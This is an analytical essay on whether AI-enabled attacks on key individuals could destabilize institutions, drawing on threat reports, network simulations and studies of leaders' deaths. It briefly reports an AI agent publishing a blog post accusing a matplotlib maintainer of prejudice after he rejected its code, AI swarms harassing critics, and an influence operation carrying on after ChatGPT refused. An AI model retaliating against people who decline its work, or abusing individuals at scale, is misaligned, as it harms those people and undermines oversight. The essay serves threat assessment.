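# Would AI-enabled attacks on key individuals destabilize institutions?

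## The claim and what would have to be true

A threat model describes who might attack what, by what means and with what result. Proponents of one recent threat model expect that a person, group or state with AI tools could disrupt a government, court, company or technical project by harassing, impersonating or discrediting a few key individuals it depends on. A key individual is someone whose loss, silence or discredit would supposedly damage an institution's work, such as the only engineer who can restart a payment system. The tools are mostly ordinary ones, such as language models, which write fluent text in any quantity, and generators that copy a real person's face or voice.

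The claim that AI-enabled attacks on key individuals would destabilize institutions assumes both that AI makes it easier to hurt a chosen person and that hurting the right person damages the institution. These assumptions need separate evidence. For example, a campaign can wreck a judge's life while the court still hears as many cases as before.

### Where the claim comes from

*Microtargeting Unmasked* (Lindsay, Brown and colleagues, 2023), a report from Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab, makes the fullest statement of the claim. The US Secret Service and the Army Cyber Institute sponsored it. Microtargeting ordinarily means using personal data to tailor advertising or political messages to narrow groups. Lindsay and colleagues expect that within a decade adversaries will use the same kind of data against "high-value individuals" in the military, law enforcement and civilian leadership,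 in order to "stigmatize, extort, and even assassinate" them. Adversaries who cannot reach such a person directly would go through relatives, friends or colleagues. Lindsay and colleagues think the aim would be to destabilize the leadership and decision-making of federal institutions. They also predict similar attacks on ordinary soldiers and federal employees, prominent people in finance, and vulnerable groups whose members an adversary might recruit as unwitting proxies.

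These predictions come from a structured kind of storytelling. In November 2022, officials, officers, academics and people from industry met for two days at the University of Texas at Austin. Using trend research and expert interviews, they wrote more than 30 scenarios over three rounds, each about an imagined person facing a future threat in a particular place. The research team then sorted the stories by theme, and the four main themes became the four findings. In "Scandal at the Bank", state-backed hackers steal the identity of a bank chairman's wife and ruin her with faked audio and video. She kills herself, and her death ends her husband's political career and his management of the bank's assets. In "Private Jane's Secrets", a humiliated army armorer kills herself on a livestream, and after the outcry her whole unit is temporarily unfit to serve.

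Stories like these can show a defender where to look, but not how likely the danger is. The organizers wanted threats, so participants had little reason to write a story in which a bank's board appoints a new chairman and the customers notice nothing. Harm to a person leads to harm to an institution in these stories because the writers chose to make it so. Counting how many stories share a theme doesn't help either, since the count mostly reflects what was already on the participants' minds. Nine of the 21 named participants worked for the Secret Service, whose job is to protect high-value individuals, and the participants drew on a common set of research inputs. Lindsay and colleagues call the process "not definitive" and a starting place, but their summary repeatedly uses "will" and is much more confident.

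The definition of a high-value target also means that no failed prediction could count against the model. The authors cite the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who define one as a target the enemy commander "requires for the successful completion of the mission". That is nearly testable, because one could check whether the mission fails without the person. But the authors also include people who are useful only as a route to somebody else, and they add that it will usually be difficult, perhaps impossible, to tell who was a high-value individual until after an attack. If an attack did not have the predicted effect, the victim could be judged not to have been a high-value individual.

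Research on AI has also produced versions of this idea. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities, coordinate with each other, adapt to replies and need little human oversight. Most of the harms it describes would come through mass opinion, but one involves attacks on individuals. A swarm could cheaply direct tailored abuse at a politician, academic, whistleblower or journalist, who might withdraw from public life before anyone worked out that the critics were machines. The paper presents this as a conditional claim, and the harm it describes is the loss of a critical voice in public debate, which is serious but less severe than an institution becoming unable to do its job.

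At least one small incident has occurred in a technical project. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent, and the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison (2026) quotes Shambaugh calling this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". Shambaugh, the gatekeeper, is the key individual here, and the supply chain is the software that relies on matplotlib.

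The most sweeping version of the claim concerns a whole field, including its leaders. In *AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks* (2023), posted on the forum LessWrong, a user called Trevor argued that AI safety, a field with some 300 people working exclusively on the problem, was badly exposed to manipulation. A "clown attack" makes low-status people the visible advocates of an idea so that everyone else avoids it. Trevor reasoned that intelligence agencies and large technology firms can use behavioural data on millions of people to find such weaknesses by automated trial and error, and that they have a motive to exploit them against a community that might slow AI down.

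One commenter replied that "basically nothing in it is true", arguing that people are far more robust than software. A flaw in an operating system can give an attacker total control, while a human "flaw" such as a taste for junk food makes someone eat perhaps 5% more. Another commenter found the comparison too comforting, because religions and political parties already get people to act against their own interests with no special access to their minds. A third thought it about 70% likely that someone had carried out a clown attack deliberately, but saw no evidence that the practice was widespread or that AI companies used it. The main question is how much a skilled manipulator can influence one particular person. Trevor argued from capability and motive and gave no measurement of that influence.

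Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) deals with the seizure of a state, and attacks on key individuals play only a small part in it. In one hypothetical scenario, a chief executive who already controls factories and a robot workforce orders an army of tiny drones to "neutralise key military and government officials". The main risk the report describes is that leaders could replace soldiers and civil servants, whose cooperation every ruler now needs, with AI systems loyal to one person. If this account of coups is right, removing a handful of officials would do little to help an attacker seize power, because the attacker would still lack the cooperation of everyone else.

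### The attacks

These accounts use overlapping words for different acts. The table fixes the terms, with an invented example of each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Repeated threats, abuse or hostile contact aimed at one person | Thousands of fake accounts insult a journalist every day |
| Swatting | A hoax emergency report meant to send armed police to an address or building | A caller invents a hostage-taking at a judge's house |
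| Doxxing | Publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them | A forum user posts an election clerk's home address |
| Impersonation | Posing as a key individual in order to use that person's authority | A caller with a finance director's cloned voice orders a payment |
| Deepfake | AI-made audio, image or video of a real person saying or doing what they did not | A minister appears on video admitting to a bribe she never took |
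| Discrediting | Damaging a person's reputation so that others stop trusting or following them | Forged emails persuade a board that its chief scientist invented data |
| Decapitation | Removing an organization's leader by killing, capture or arrest | Police arrest the head of a cartel |

Swatting and doxxing are forms of harassment. A deepfake is a tool, which can serve impersonation or discrediting equally well.

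One real campaign used all three kinds of attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who used the model to edit status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The work appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and its tactics included mass posting against dissidents. According to Taiwan News, operators also posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their statements had broken the law. The user also asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but later status reports suggested that the operation had gone ahead without it. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo calling these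 operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained".

Most of the people in that campaign were critics of a government, and only the prime minister clearly fits the definition of a key individual. The fake immigration officials claimed to represent an agency but did not pose as any named person in it, and their victim was the dissident. AI-assisted abuse probably falls mostly on people who are not key individuals. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts malicious uses of AI agents by target. It lists impersonation, scams, blackmail and harassment as attacks on individuals, and its examples are a romance-scam victim, a former partner and a former employer. A large and harmful rise in AI-assisted abuse could still affect few people on whom an institution depends.

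### Four levels of outcome

If the director of a county election office starts to receive hundreds of threats a week, the effects can stop at any of four levels.

1. Harm to the person: she sleeps badly, moves her children to another school and pays for cameras.
2. Slower work: her staff spend their mornings with the police, and routine tasks slip by a few days.
3. Loss of a core function: the office can't hold the election, or can't certify the result by the legal deadline.
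4. Change of control: she resigns, and the people behind the threats get their own candidate into the post.

From here on, "destabilize" means to cause an institution to lose a core function or change control. The lower levels also matter, and the first may be the worst thing that ever happens to the director, but they don't count as destabilization. The levels don't always occur in order. If a smear drives out a minister and a rival takes over the next morning, control has changed without any interruption to the ministry's work.

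Much writing on the subject doesn't separate the levels of harm. When Lindsay and colleagues predict that attacks will "degrade the decision-making" of federal institutions, they could mean slower work or lost function. Their main historical example of a ruined reputation is Richard Jewell, the security guard who found the bombs in Atlanta's Olympic park in 1996, then fell under suspicion and fought for a long time to clear his name. The case clearly harmed Jewell, but they don't trace any damage to an institution from it.

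### Five links

For an AI-enabled attack on a key individual to destabilize an institution, five things would have to be true together.

1. AI makes such attacks more numerous or more effective.
2. The attacks remove, silence, coerce or discredit the target, or let the attacker borrow the target's authority.
3. The target is hard to replace.
4. The loss spreads from that person's work to a core function.
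5. Repair is slower than the harm.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems when read as a story. As an illustration, if each link had a 50% chance of holding, given the links before it, the whole chain would hold about 3% of the time. At 80% per link, it would hold about a third of the time. An attacker can try again, but attempts on the same institution aren't independent. If they were, twenty attempts at 3% each would give nearly an even chance of at least one success. Repetition helps with the parts that depend on luck, such as whether a given official gives in. It helps much less against a ministry with three capable deputies, because every attempt faces the same deputies.

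Evidence on the first link, from tests of AI tools and records of actual campaigns, is mixed so far. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of a swarm (memory, adaptive planning, consistent personas) are already emerging, though nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. More attacks may also not be more effective. Schroeder and colleagues note that in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand, 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes the limits of cost and speed that held such operations back. However, OpenAI found that some AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.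 Refusals by the models also limit attacks, but only partly. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-linked group that asked for insults against the dissident Li Ying, and the models refused to write personal attacks on him. The operation against Japan's prime minister suggests that an operator can get around a refusal by doing without that model.

Evidence of how attacks affect their targets comes from records of swatting and doxxing, surveys of officials, staffing data, case reports of impersonation, and experiments with false scandals. Coercion is the hardest effect to observe, because a judge who softens a ruling out of fear leaves no record of doing so. The limited evidence of coercion comes mostly from asking people.

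How hard a target is to replace depends on redundancy, the number of people who can perform the same function, and on replacement time, the wait until someone else does the work about as well. The best evidence on this is unrelated to AI and comes from natural experiments in firms and laboratories, which use chance events such as sudden deaths in place of random assignment. Impersonating someone, such as a finance director, doesn't remove them from their job, so the test there is whether colleagues can tell a false order from a true one before they carry it out.

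Theory, simulations and studies of states, militant groups and cartels that lost their leaders all bear on how far the effects of such a loss spread. The same studies also help in judging how quickly an institution recovers, if they follow it for long enough. Recovery also depends heavily on timing. A bank may never recover a payment that left in ten minutes. A false scandal on the eve of a vote affects voters before anyone can answer it, while the same scandal about a judge with a lifetime appointment leaves years for a correction.

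Much of the strongest evidence concerns people who died, many of them killed, so it is an imperfect guide to the effects of harassment. Death is final, everyone knows the post is vacant, and any rules of succession take effect. A harassed official may be back at work the next day, and a discredited one may clear her name, as Jewell did, so a study of deaths will tend to overstate the effect of a single episode of harassment. In other respects it may understate the danger. Harassment is easy to repeat, and an attacker can also target the successor, or a dozen colleagues at once. Having backups doesn't protect an institution against such correlated loss, in which one cause removes several people. A frightened or blackmailed official may also stay in the post and do the job badly, and nobody looks for a replacement because nobody knows one is needed.

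## When the loss of one person spreads: theory and simulation

An attack on one person can stop a court or a company from working only if it also disrupts other people's work. The best-known argument that this could happen comes from physics and concerns networks in general.

### The case for hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) examines how well a network holds together as it loses nodes, which can stand for routers, web pages or people. It compares exponential networks, in which nearly every node has about the same number of links, with scale-free networks, in which most nodes have only one or two links and a few hubs have a great many. In the paper's scale-free model, the share of nodes with k links falls in proportion to 1/k³, slowly enough for very large hubs to occur.

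They built one network of each type with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Then they deleted nodes, at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of steps between two nodes and the size of the largest connected piece.

Random losses hardly affected the scale-free network, because they mostly hit nodes with few links. Losing 5% of its nodes at random left the average distance between nodes unchanged, while losing the best-connected 5% doubled it. The network broke into small fragments when about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected, had been removed. The exponential network, which has no hubs, was affected about equally by random and targeted removal and broke apart at about 28%. A map of the real Internet with 6,209 nodes was more fragile and broke apart after losing its best-connected 3%.

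One could read an organization chart this way. If every request in a ministry passes through one chief of staff, random resignations would mostly affect less central people, and an attacker who targets the chief of staff would do far more harm than a typical resignation.

But these numbers give little support to a threat model about a handful of people. Eighteen per cent of 10,000 is 1,800 nodes, and even the top 3% of that Internet map is about 186. Some groups of people also depend less on hubs than the Internet does. *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation* (da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues, 2020) reconstructed a criminal forum on the dark web that Brazilian police had raided. Breaking its connections completely would have required removing about 60% of its core users, and the real arrests did about as much damage as random losses would have done. The network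 models also only measure whether a path exists between two nodes, and a tax office could still collect taxes after splitting into branches that never speak to each other.

According to *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022), the headline result is famous well beyond academia, but its caveats, though known to experts, have had much less attention. A very important caveat for institutions is that in the model, deleted nodes stay deleted and the survivors never form new links. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review published after the original result, grants that robustness "almost always has a dynamical component" but considers only structure. Leaving out new links is reasonable for routers, which can redirect traffic along existing routes but can't lay new cables, but it is less reasonable for institutions, where a clerk whose supervisor disappears can call someone else.

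The static model still applies if the attacks come fast enough. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police*, a study of a network drawn from police intelligence, states that a network needs some characteristic time to settle into a new arrangement after an attack. If further removals arrive before then, one can ignore the network's ability to adapt. If they arrive later, the outcome depends on how well the network repairs itself.

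### What happens when people can find replacements

Public Safety Canada's *Criminal Network Disruption* (2016) summarizes a simulation by Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot (2014) in which the network could repair itself. The researchers used Dutch police intelligence and arrest records from 2008 to 2012 to map a network of people involved in growing cannabis and identify their jobs. Coordinators and the owners of "growshops" linked the different jobs in the chain. Specialists, such as those who tampered with the electricity supply, also looked like weak points.

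The researchers then removed people in five ways. Two targeted people with influential positions in the network, two targeted people with valuable skills or roles, and one was random. They used three algorithms to model how the network recovered. None of the five strategies disrupted it, and in some cases it became more efficient, probably because it had been running inefficiently with no pressure to change until the losses forced it to reorganize. Intervention worked better against recently established networks than against old ones. The researchers also expected sustained pressure to work eventually, because each reorganization makes a criminal network more visible to the police. That last effect has no obvious counterpart in courts or hospitals, because they already operate openly.

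A newer model gives position in the network somewhat more weight. *The Paradox of Intervention* (van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees, 2025) fits its model to Dutch police data for 2006 to 2023 and lets simulated criminals change both their contacts and whether they take part in crime. Arresting go-betweens, the people who lie on the most paths between others, was among the most effective ways to reduce crime, but the reduction didn't last. The paper's real-world example is Operation Venetic, in which French, British and Dutch police made more than 800 arrests in 2020. Within months the Dutch authorities were reporting massive drug seizures in Rotterdam. Those seizures may partly reflect harder searching by police, but British drug markets also rebounded quickly. According to the University of Amsterdam's summary of the published version, *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks*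 (2025), arrests can fragment a network into smaller, more organized groups without making it collapse.

Kathleen Carley of Carnegie Mellon University had come to a similar view two decades earlier, using simulated organizations whose members learn, forget and choose whom to consult. In *Dynamic Network Analysis*, she removed the member with the highest "cognitive load", a measure of how many people, tasks and resources someone must track. Several new leaders emerged, each more directive than the old one. Networks could generally "heal themselves", because people who had lost a contact looked for another, but whether a network healed depended on its structure and on how many people it lost and how often.

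In another paper, *Inhibiting Adaptation*, Carley tested how much the choice of target matters by simulating 36 combinations of conditions. These varied who left (the leader, the best-connected member or a random member), how the group was organized, how members looked for information and whether they had a shared database. People kept leaving throughout each run. The average accuracy of the group's work was close to 60 whoever left, and the three choices of target differed by less than one point. Their order also changed with the other conditions. Sustained losses had a clearer effect. They kept one common type of network performing below its potential for the whole run, whereas hierarchies in earlier simulations had recovered quickly from the loss of a leader.

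Tsvetovat and Carley (2005), in *Structural Knowledge and Success of Anti-Terrorist Activity*, explain that removing central people fails in the long run because others who occupy nearly the same position in the network replace them. An organization without such people cannot rely on this kind of recovery.

Some results are less reassuring. *Criminal network vulnerabilities and adaptations* (2017) simulated criminal networks with and without adaptation and found that removing go-betweens disrupted them in the fewest steps. Duxbury and Haynie (2020), in *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, modelled 7,295 users of a darknet drug market and found that removing structurally important users worked when done on a large scale. When attacks reached only a small part of the market, removing many minor users deterred more trade. *Dynamics and disruption* followed two real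 Dutch jihadi networks after police interventions, and one fell apart while the other became more cohesive.

Most of these studies find that a person's position in the network makes some difference to the initial damage from losing them. They differ on how long the damage lasts, which depends on how the modeller lets people find replacements. It is also unclear how closely criminal networks resemble public institutions. A drug network can recruit a member's relative within days, while a court may wait a year for a new judge. But a court has written procedures, colleagues trained in the same law and a public list of who does what.

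*Calling The Dead* (Livas, Renshaw and Butts, 2023) studied the radio calls of 17 groups of Port Authority responders at the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. The researchers kept the first half of each group's real log, silenced between 5% and 50% of its members, and simulated the next 600 calls with a model fitted to that group's habits. Earlier studies held the pattern of calls fixed and found that the same networks were very vulnerable to the loss of hubs. When the simulated responders could adapt, the groups became better connected. The average member could get a message to 21.8% of the group, compared with 11.2% when nobody was silenced, and about 80% of the members who had not yet spoken began to transmit, compared with 41%.

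The survivors also wasted calls on people who could no longer answer. With half the members gone, these made up 38% of all calls in groups trained for emergencies and 32% in the others. The trained groups adapted more slowly, particularly when they lost their official coordinators.

Part of the improvement comes from the design. Every run produced 600 calls regardless of how many people remained, so each survivor made more calls. A real group that lost half its members might have made fewer. Livas and colleagues also measured how far a message could travel, not whether anyone evacuated a building in time.

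*How teams adapt to exogenous shocks* (Edgerton, Cranmer and Finomore, 2022) reports an experiment with real people. Fifty-two teams of eight students who knew each other played ten rounds of a game against a computer, dividing troops between three battlefields. After the fifth round, 33 of the teams lost their best-connected member. Those teams won 21% of their rounds before the loss and 41% after it, while the intact teams went from 14% to 35%. Both groups improved with practice, and the loss had no statistically significant effect on winning. However, it reduced communication relative to the intact teams and further isolated members who were already on the edge of the group.

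This is the cleanest test of the hub argument on people, but it was an easy one for the teams to pass. The task was simple, and the computer lost as many troops as the team did, so the departure took away only that member's help with coordination. With 52 teams, a moderate effect on winning could also have gone undetected.

### Why some people are easy to replace

Organization theory explains much of this by separating the job from the person who does it. The sociologist Max Weber treated that separation as a mark of bureaucracy, in which authority belongs to the office, so whoever holds the office can give valid orders. Written rules let a newcomer handle routine cases on the first day. A deputy who already knows the work can take over almost immediately. A succession procedure settles who takes over before anyone has a reason to fight about it, and such a fight can do more damage than the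 vacancy.

Shared knowledge matters too. In the research that Carley reviews, organizations adapted better when several people had access to the same resources and tasks, and when members had an accurate picture of who knew what and who was doing what. Spare capacity helps for a similar reason, and an office that cuts all its idle time loses that reserve. Livas and colleagues describe experiments on ant colonies, where up to half the workers may be idle at any time. When researchers removed the busiest ants, idle ones took over and the colony stayed as active as before.

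Rules can hinder people when the situation is new. Livas and colleagues cite research on disaster response in which specialized mid-level staff followed standard procedures too rigidly, while teams free to act on their own experience tended to do better. A hub can also sometimes help a team. Edgerton and colleagues cite an experiment by Argote and others (2018) in which centralized teams coordinated worse than decentralized ones when membership was stable, but better when members came and went often, possibly because a hub who stays can bring each newcomer up to date.

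The opposite conditions make someone hard to replace. That person may be the only one with the necessary knowledge, as in some software projects with a single maintainer. Colleagues may follow the person rather than the office, a possibility Jenna Jordan and Bryan Price consider in their theories of militant groups. The law may require a particular person's signature, or a successor may need approval from an outside body that acts slowly. None of these conditions tracks seniority very closely. A president usually has a designated successor, while the only technician who understands the payroll database may be junior and have no deputy.

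### Counting empty posts

A campaign of threats can also wear an institution down without removing anybody irreplaceable. A simple formula gives the number of posts that will be empty at a typical moment:

average vacancies = posts × yearly departure rate × replacement time in years

Suppose an election authority has 100 posts, 10% of its staff leave each year, and it takes half a year to fill a post. With ten departures a year and a half-year gap after each, an average of 5 posts are vacant at any time. If threats raise departures to 30% a year, the average rises to 15. If the threats also deter applicants, so that filling a post takes a full year, the average rises to 30.

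The formula slightly overstates the problem because it counts departures from empty posts as well as filled ones. Dividing the result by 1 + (departure rate × replacement time) corrects for this by applying the departure rate only to filled posts.

| Departures per year | Time to refill a post | Average vacancies, simple formula | Average vacancies, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months | 5 | 4.8 |
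| 30% | 6 months | 15 | 13 |
| 30% | 12 months | 30 | 23 |

By comparison, driving out the authority's director once a year adds one departure, or half a vacancy on average. By the simple formula, going from 5 vacancies to 30 at the original hiring speed would take about 50 more departures every year. Slow hiring has such a large effect because it lengthens the gap after every departure, including retirements unrelated to the threats.

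Whether this destabilizes the authority depends on how many staff it can lose and still function. If it needs 80 staff to run an election, 15 vacancies mean overtime and delays, but with either 23 or 30 it can't do its job. The same campaign could therefore look tolerable for years and then stop a core function after a fairly small change in recruitment.

### Backups that fail together

Redundancy protects less when losses are correlated. Suppose three people can each authorize an emergency payment, and each is unavailable 10% of the time, independently of the others. All three are unavailable together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year.

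Now add a 5% chance, at any given moment, that a single campaign has put all three out of action. The function then fails whenever the campaign succeeds, and in the remaining 95% of cases it fails at the old rate:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1%

That is about 19 days a year, or roughly fifty times as much. Training a fourth person who is exposed to the same campaign barely helps, because the total stays at about 5.0%. Halving the chance of the shared failure lowers it to about 2.6%. A backup in another city, whose name and address the attackers don't have, gives more protection than several in the same office.

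The 5% figure is only an illustration, and the answer depends almost entirely on it. An estimate for a real institution would require knowing how often a single campaign disables everyone who can perform a function, rather than frightening one of them.

### When the rank of the target matters more

Both calculations suggest that simultaneous attacks and slow replacement matter more than the victims' seniority. The simulations mostly fit this, since single removals usually did temporary damage while large or sustained losses did more. Livas and colleagues cite a similar theoretical result, that an organization can repair itself indefinitely if attacks are far enough apart relative to the time each repair takes, although it has to keep spending resources on repairs.

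This conclusion assumes that the posts are roughly interchangeable and that the institution can wait. The first assumption fails if only one engineer has working knowledge of a system, because losing that engineer can end the core function even when just 1 post in 100 is vacant. The second fails if the absent person has to certify a result before midnight.

The calculations also leave out impersonation and blackmail, which don't remove anyone from their post. Seniority matters a great deal in impersonation, because a forged order from a finance director can move money that one from a clerk cannot.

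Finally, the calculations leave out changes of control. Where one person decides policy, a successor with different preferences can change the direction of the state, even if the post is filled immediately.

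## What happens to states when rulers die, are killed or are captured

Heads of state are the most obvious key individuals, and enough of them have died in office for researchers to study the consequences statistically. The main difficulty is that rulers seldom leave office at random. An assassin may strike because a country is already in turmoil, and a coup usually follows a quarrel that would have destabilized the government anyway. When a regime collapses soon after its ruler's murder, both events may have the same cause.

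### Assassinations that succeeded and failed

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken dealt with this problem in *Hit or Miss?* (2009) by comparing assassinations that killed a leader with attempts that failed. They collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, leaving out coups, in which a group kills the ruler to take power itself. They counted 251 of these attempts as serious because the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a gun or detonating a bomb. The leader died in 59 of the serious attempts.

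The method assumes that luck largely determines whether a serious attempt kills the leader. NBER's *Do Assassinations Change History?* (2008), a summary of the working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the example of Adolf Hitler, who would probably have died in a Munich beer hall in 1939 if he had stayed 13 minutes longer, a difference that had little to do with the state of German politics. Countries where the leader survived therefore show roughly what would have happened in the other countries if those attacks had also failed. Jones and Olken tested the assumption by looking for factors that predicted which leaders died. The type of weapon did, since guns killed more reliably than bombs, but other features of the attack and conditions in the country largely didn't.

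After an autocrat was assassinated, a transition to democracy within the next year was 13 percentage points more likely than after a failed attempt. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow regular institutional procedures, and the effects were still visible a decade or more later. Assassinating a democratic leader had no such effect. Successful assassinations also intensified small conflicts and may have ended large ones sooner.

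The 13-point difference between successful and failed attempts could arise because killings help democracy or because failed attempts hurt it. To separate these effects, Jones and Olken matched countries that had an attempt with countries that seemed equally likely to have one but didn't. This comparison is less conclusive because it no longer relies on luck. It suggests that successful attempts account for most of the difference, while failed attempts slightly reduce the chance of democratization, perhaps because a surviving autocrat cracks down on the opposition.

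The data include only 59 deaths over about 130 years, some in autocracies and some in democracies. With so few cases, the study could have missed a moderate effect in democracies. Still, its finding of no effect there is hard to reconcile with the idea that a democracy depends on whoever leads it.

### Deaths in office and economic growth

A country can keep its constitution and still be governed much better or worse. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested whether individual leaders affect economic growth. Their dataset covered 1,108 leaders of 130 countries since the Second World War, of whom 105 died in office. They set aside the 28 assassinations because unrest could both provoke a killing and damage the economy. The other 77 leaders died from illness or accident, and 57 of those deaths had enough growth data from the surrounding years to use.

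Their model of growth is simple:

growth in a year = the country's usual rate + θ × leader quality + noise

"Quality" here means whatever it is about a leader that affects growth, and θ (theta) measures how strongly it does so. Jones and Olken compared average growth in the T years before each death with average growth in the T years after. If σ² is the variance of the yearly noise, and leader quality has a standard deviation of 1, then

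variance of the change in growth = 2σ²/T + 2θ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. The first term is what chance alone would produce. The second is zero if leaders don't matter, and also if every successor is just like the predecessor.

For each death, Jones and Olken divided the squared change in growth by 2σ²/T, then averaged the results. An average near 1 means growth changed no more than chance would predict, and a higher one means leaders made a difference. Suppose growth varies by 5 percentage points from year to year and T is five years. Chance alone would produce a typical change of about 3.2 points. If θ is 1.5 and successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the typical change rises to only 3.8 points. Nobody could detect that difference from a single death, so the study needed dozens.

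The estimate for θ was 1.5, so a leader one standard deviation better than another adds 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 16% larger. The effect appeared in autocracies, particularly those without parties or legislatures to constrain the ruler, but not in democracies. Monetary policy also changed substantially after leaders died, while the evidence on fiscal and trade policy was ambiguous. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars, but wars are too rare to conclude much from 57 deaths.

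This test ignores the direction of the change, so a boom after a bad ruler's death counts as much as a slump after a good one's. The study shows that autocrats differ from one another, not that losing one stops the state from working. That difference may be enough for an attacker who wants a different policy, but the attacker would also have to know what the successor will do.

### Dictators who die of natural causes

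In *When Dictators Die*, the political scientists Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude that death in office, unlike most changes of leadership, does not create an opportunity for regime change. This at first seems to contradict *Hit or Miss?*. They studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. By a regime they mean the group in power and its rules for governing, so a regime can survive any number of leaders. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, compares these deaths with other departures, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

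| Outcome | Autocrat died naturally | Autocrat left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact one year later | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of departure | 6% | 32% |
| Where the regime fell, another autocracy replaced it | 70% | 54% |

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this by the incentives of the people around the ruler. Autocrats who die of natural causes in office have ruled for an average of 16 years, and they leave behind officials who chose to support them rather than overthrow them. These officials would risk their positions and income by fighting each other, so they have a strong reason to agree on a successor quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but it went to the prime minister instead, and the political system carried on.

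The comparison with other departures is less informative than the large gaps make it seem. Coups are one way leaders leave office, so the right-hand column has a higher rate of coups partly by definition. Revolts bring down leaders and regimes together. The 87% is good evidence that regimes usually survive a leader's natural death, but the gap between 87% and 43% doesn't measure the effect of a leader dying rather than leaving office some other way.

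The main exceptions are regimes without a strong party, an active military or a royal family to settle the succession. According to Good Authority, 22% of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6% of institutionalized ones. These percentages rest on few collapses, since only about ten of the 79 regimes fell within a year, but they fit the distinction between the job and its holder. Even a weak succession procedure is often enough, since nearly four in five personalized regimes survived.

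Autocrats usually avoid naming an heir because the heir can become a rival, even though having one would seem an obvious protection against the sudden loss of a ruler. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) describes how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept real power as head of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, the successor forced him out of that post. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe after he appeared to be preparing his wife to succeed him. A rule that sets out who will choose the next leader avoids this danger because it doesn't name an heir.

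### Why the findings are compatible

Jones and Olken's work on assassinations and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's work on natural deaths measure different outcomes. *Hit or Miss?* asks how much more often a country becomes democratic, while *When Dictators Die* asks how often a regime survives. Suppose 5% of autocracies became democracies in the year after a failed attempt and 18% did so after a successful one. That would be a large effect of 13 points, yet 82% of the killings would still have brought no democracy. (The other 13%, the share of regimes that fell within a year of a natural death, has no connection with this figure.)

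A regime can also fall without a democracy replacing it. By Good Authority's figures, only about three of the roughly ten regimes that fell within a year of a ruler's natural death gave way to democracies. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that about half of all regime changes were from one autocracy to another.

The studies also use different comparison groups. Jones and Olken compare rulers who died with rulers who narrowly survived, which isolates the effect of the death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz compare rulers who died with rulers who lost power in other ways, often because their supporters had already turned on them.

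Before a natural death, an illness often gives insiders weeks or years to prepare, and a ruler who reaches old age in office has usually kept their loyalty. An assassination comes without warning and may kill a ruler whose supporters are already divided. For judging a threat from these studies, natural deaths are therefore a fairly easy test of an institution and assassinations a harder one. The capture of a president by a foreign army and the killing of a whole leadership by air strikes, both of which happened in 2026, fit neither group well.

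### Venezuela after Maduro

US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas early on January 3, 2026, in an operation that lasted about two and a half hours. They took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took office as acting president two days later. The ruling movement had also lost its leader in 2013, when Hugo Chávez died and Maduro took over.

Most of the leadership stayed. Rodríguez's brother Jorge remained head of the National Assembly, and Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful men under Maduro, kept his influence over internal security. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Limits of Leadership Decapitation* argues that a network of commanders, intelligence services, politicians and illicit financiers had long governed Venezuela and had not fractured. Rodríguez did remove the long-serving defence minister, Vladimir Padrino López.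 The essay treats this as a significant shift in the balance of power but not a challenge to the most entrenched figures.

Policy changed much more than personnel. The new government released hundreds of political prisoners and opened the oil industry to private companies. The United States lifted sanctions on the oil trade and gained great influence over the country's finances and foreign policy. Talks with the opposition began in August, and the opposition leader María Corina Machado later returned from exile.

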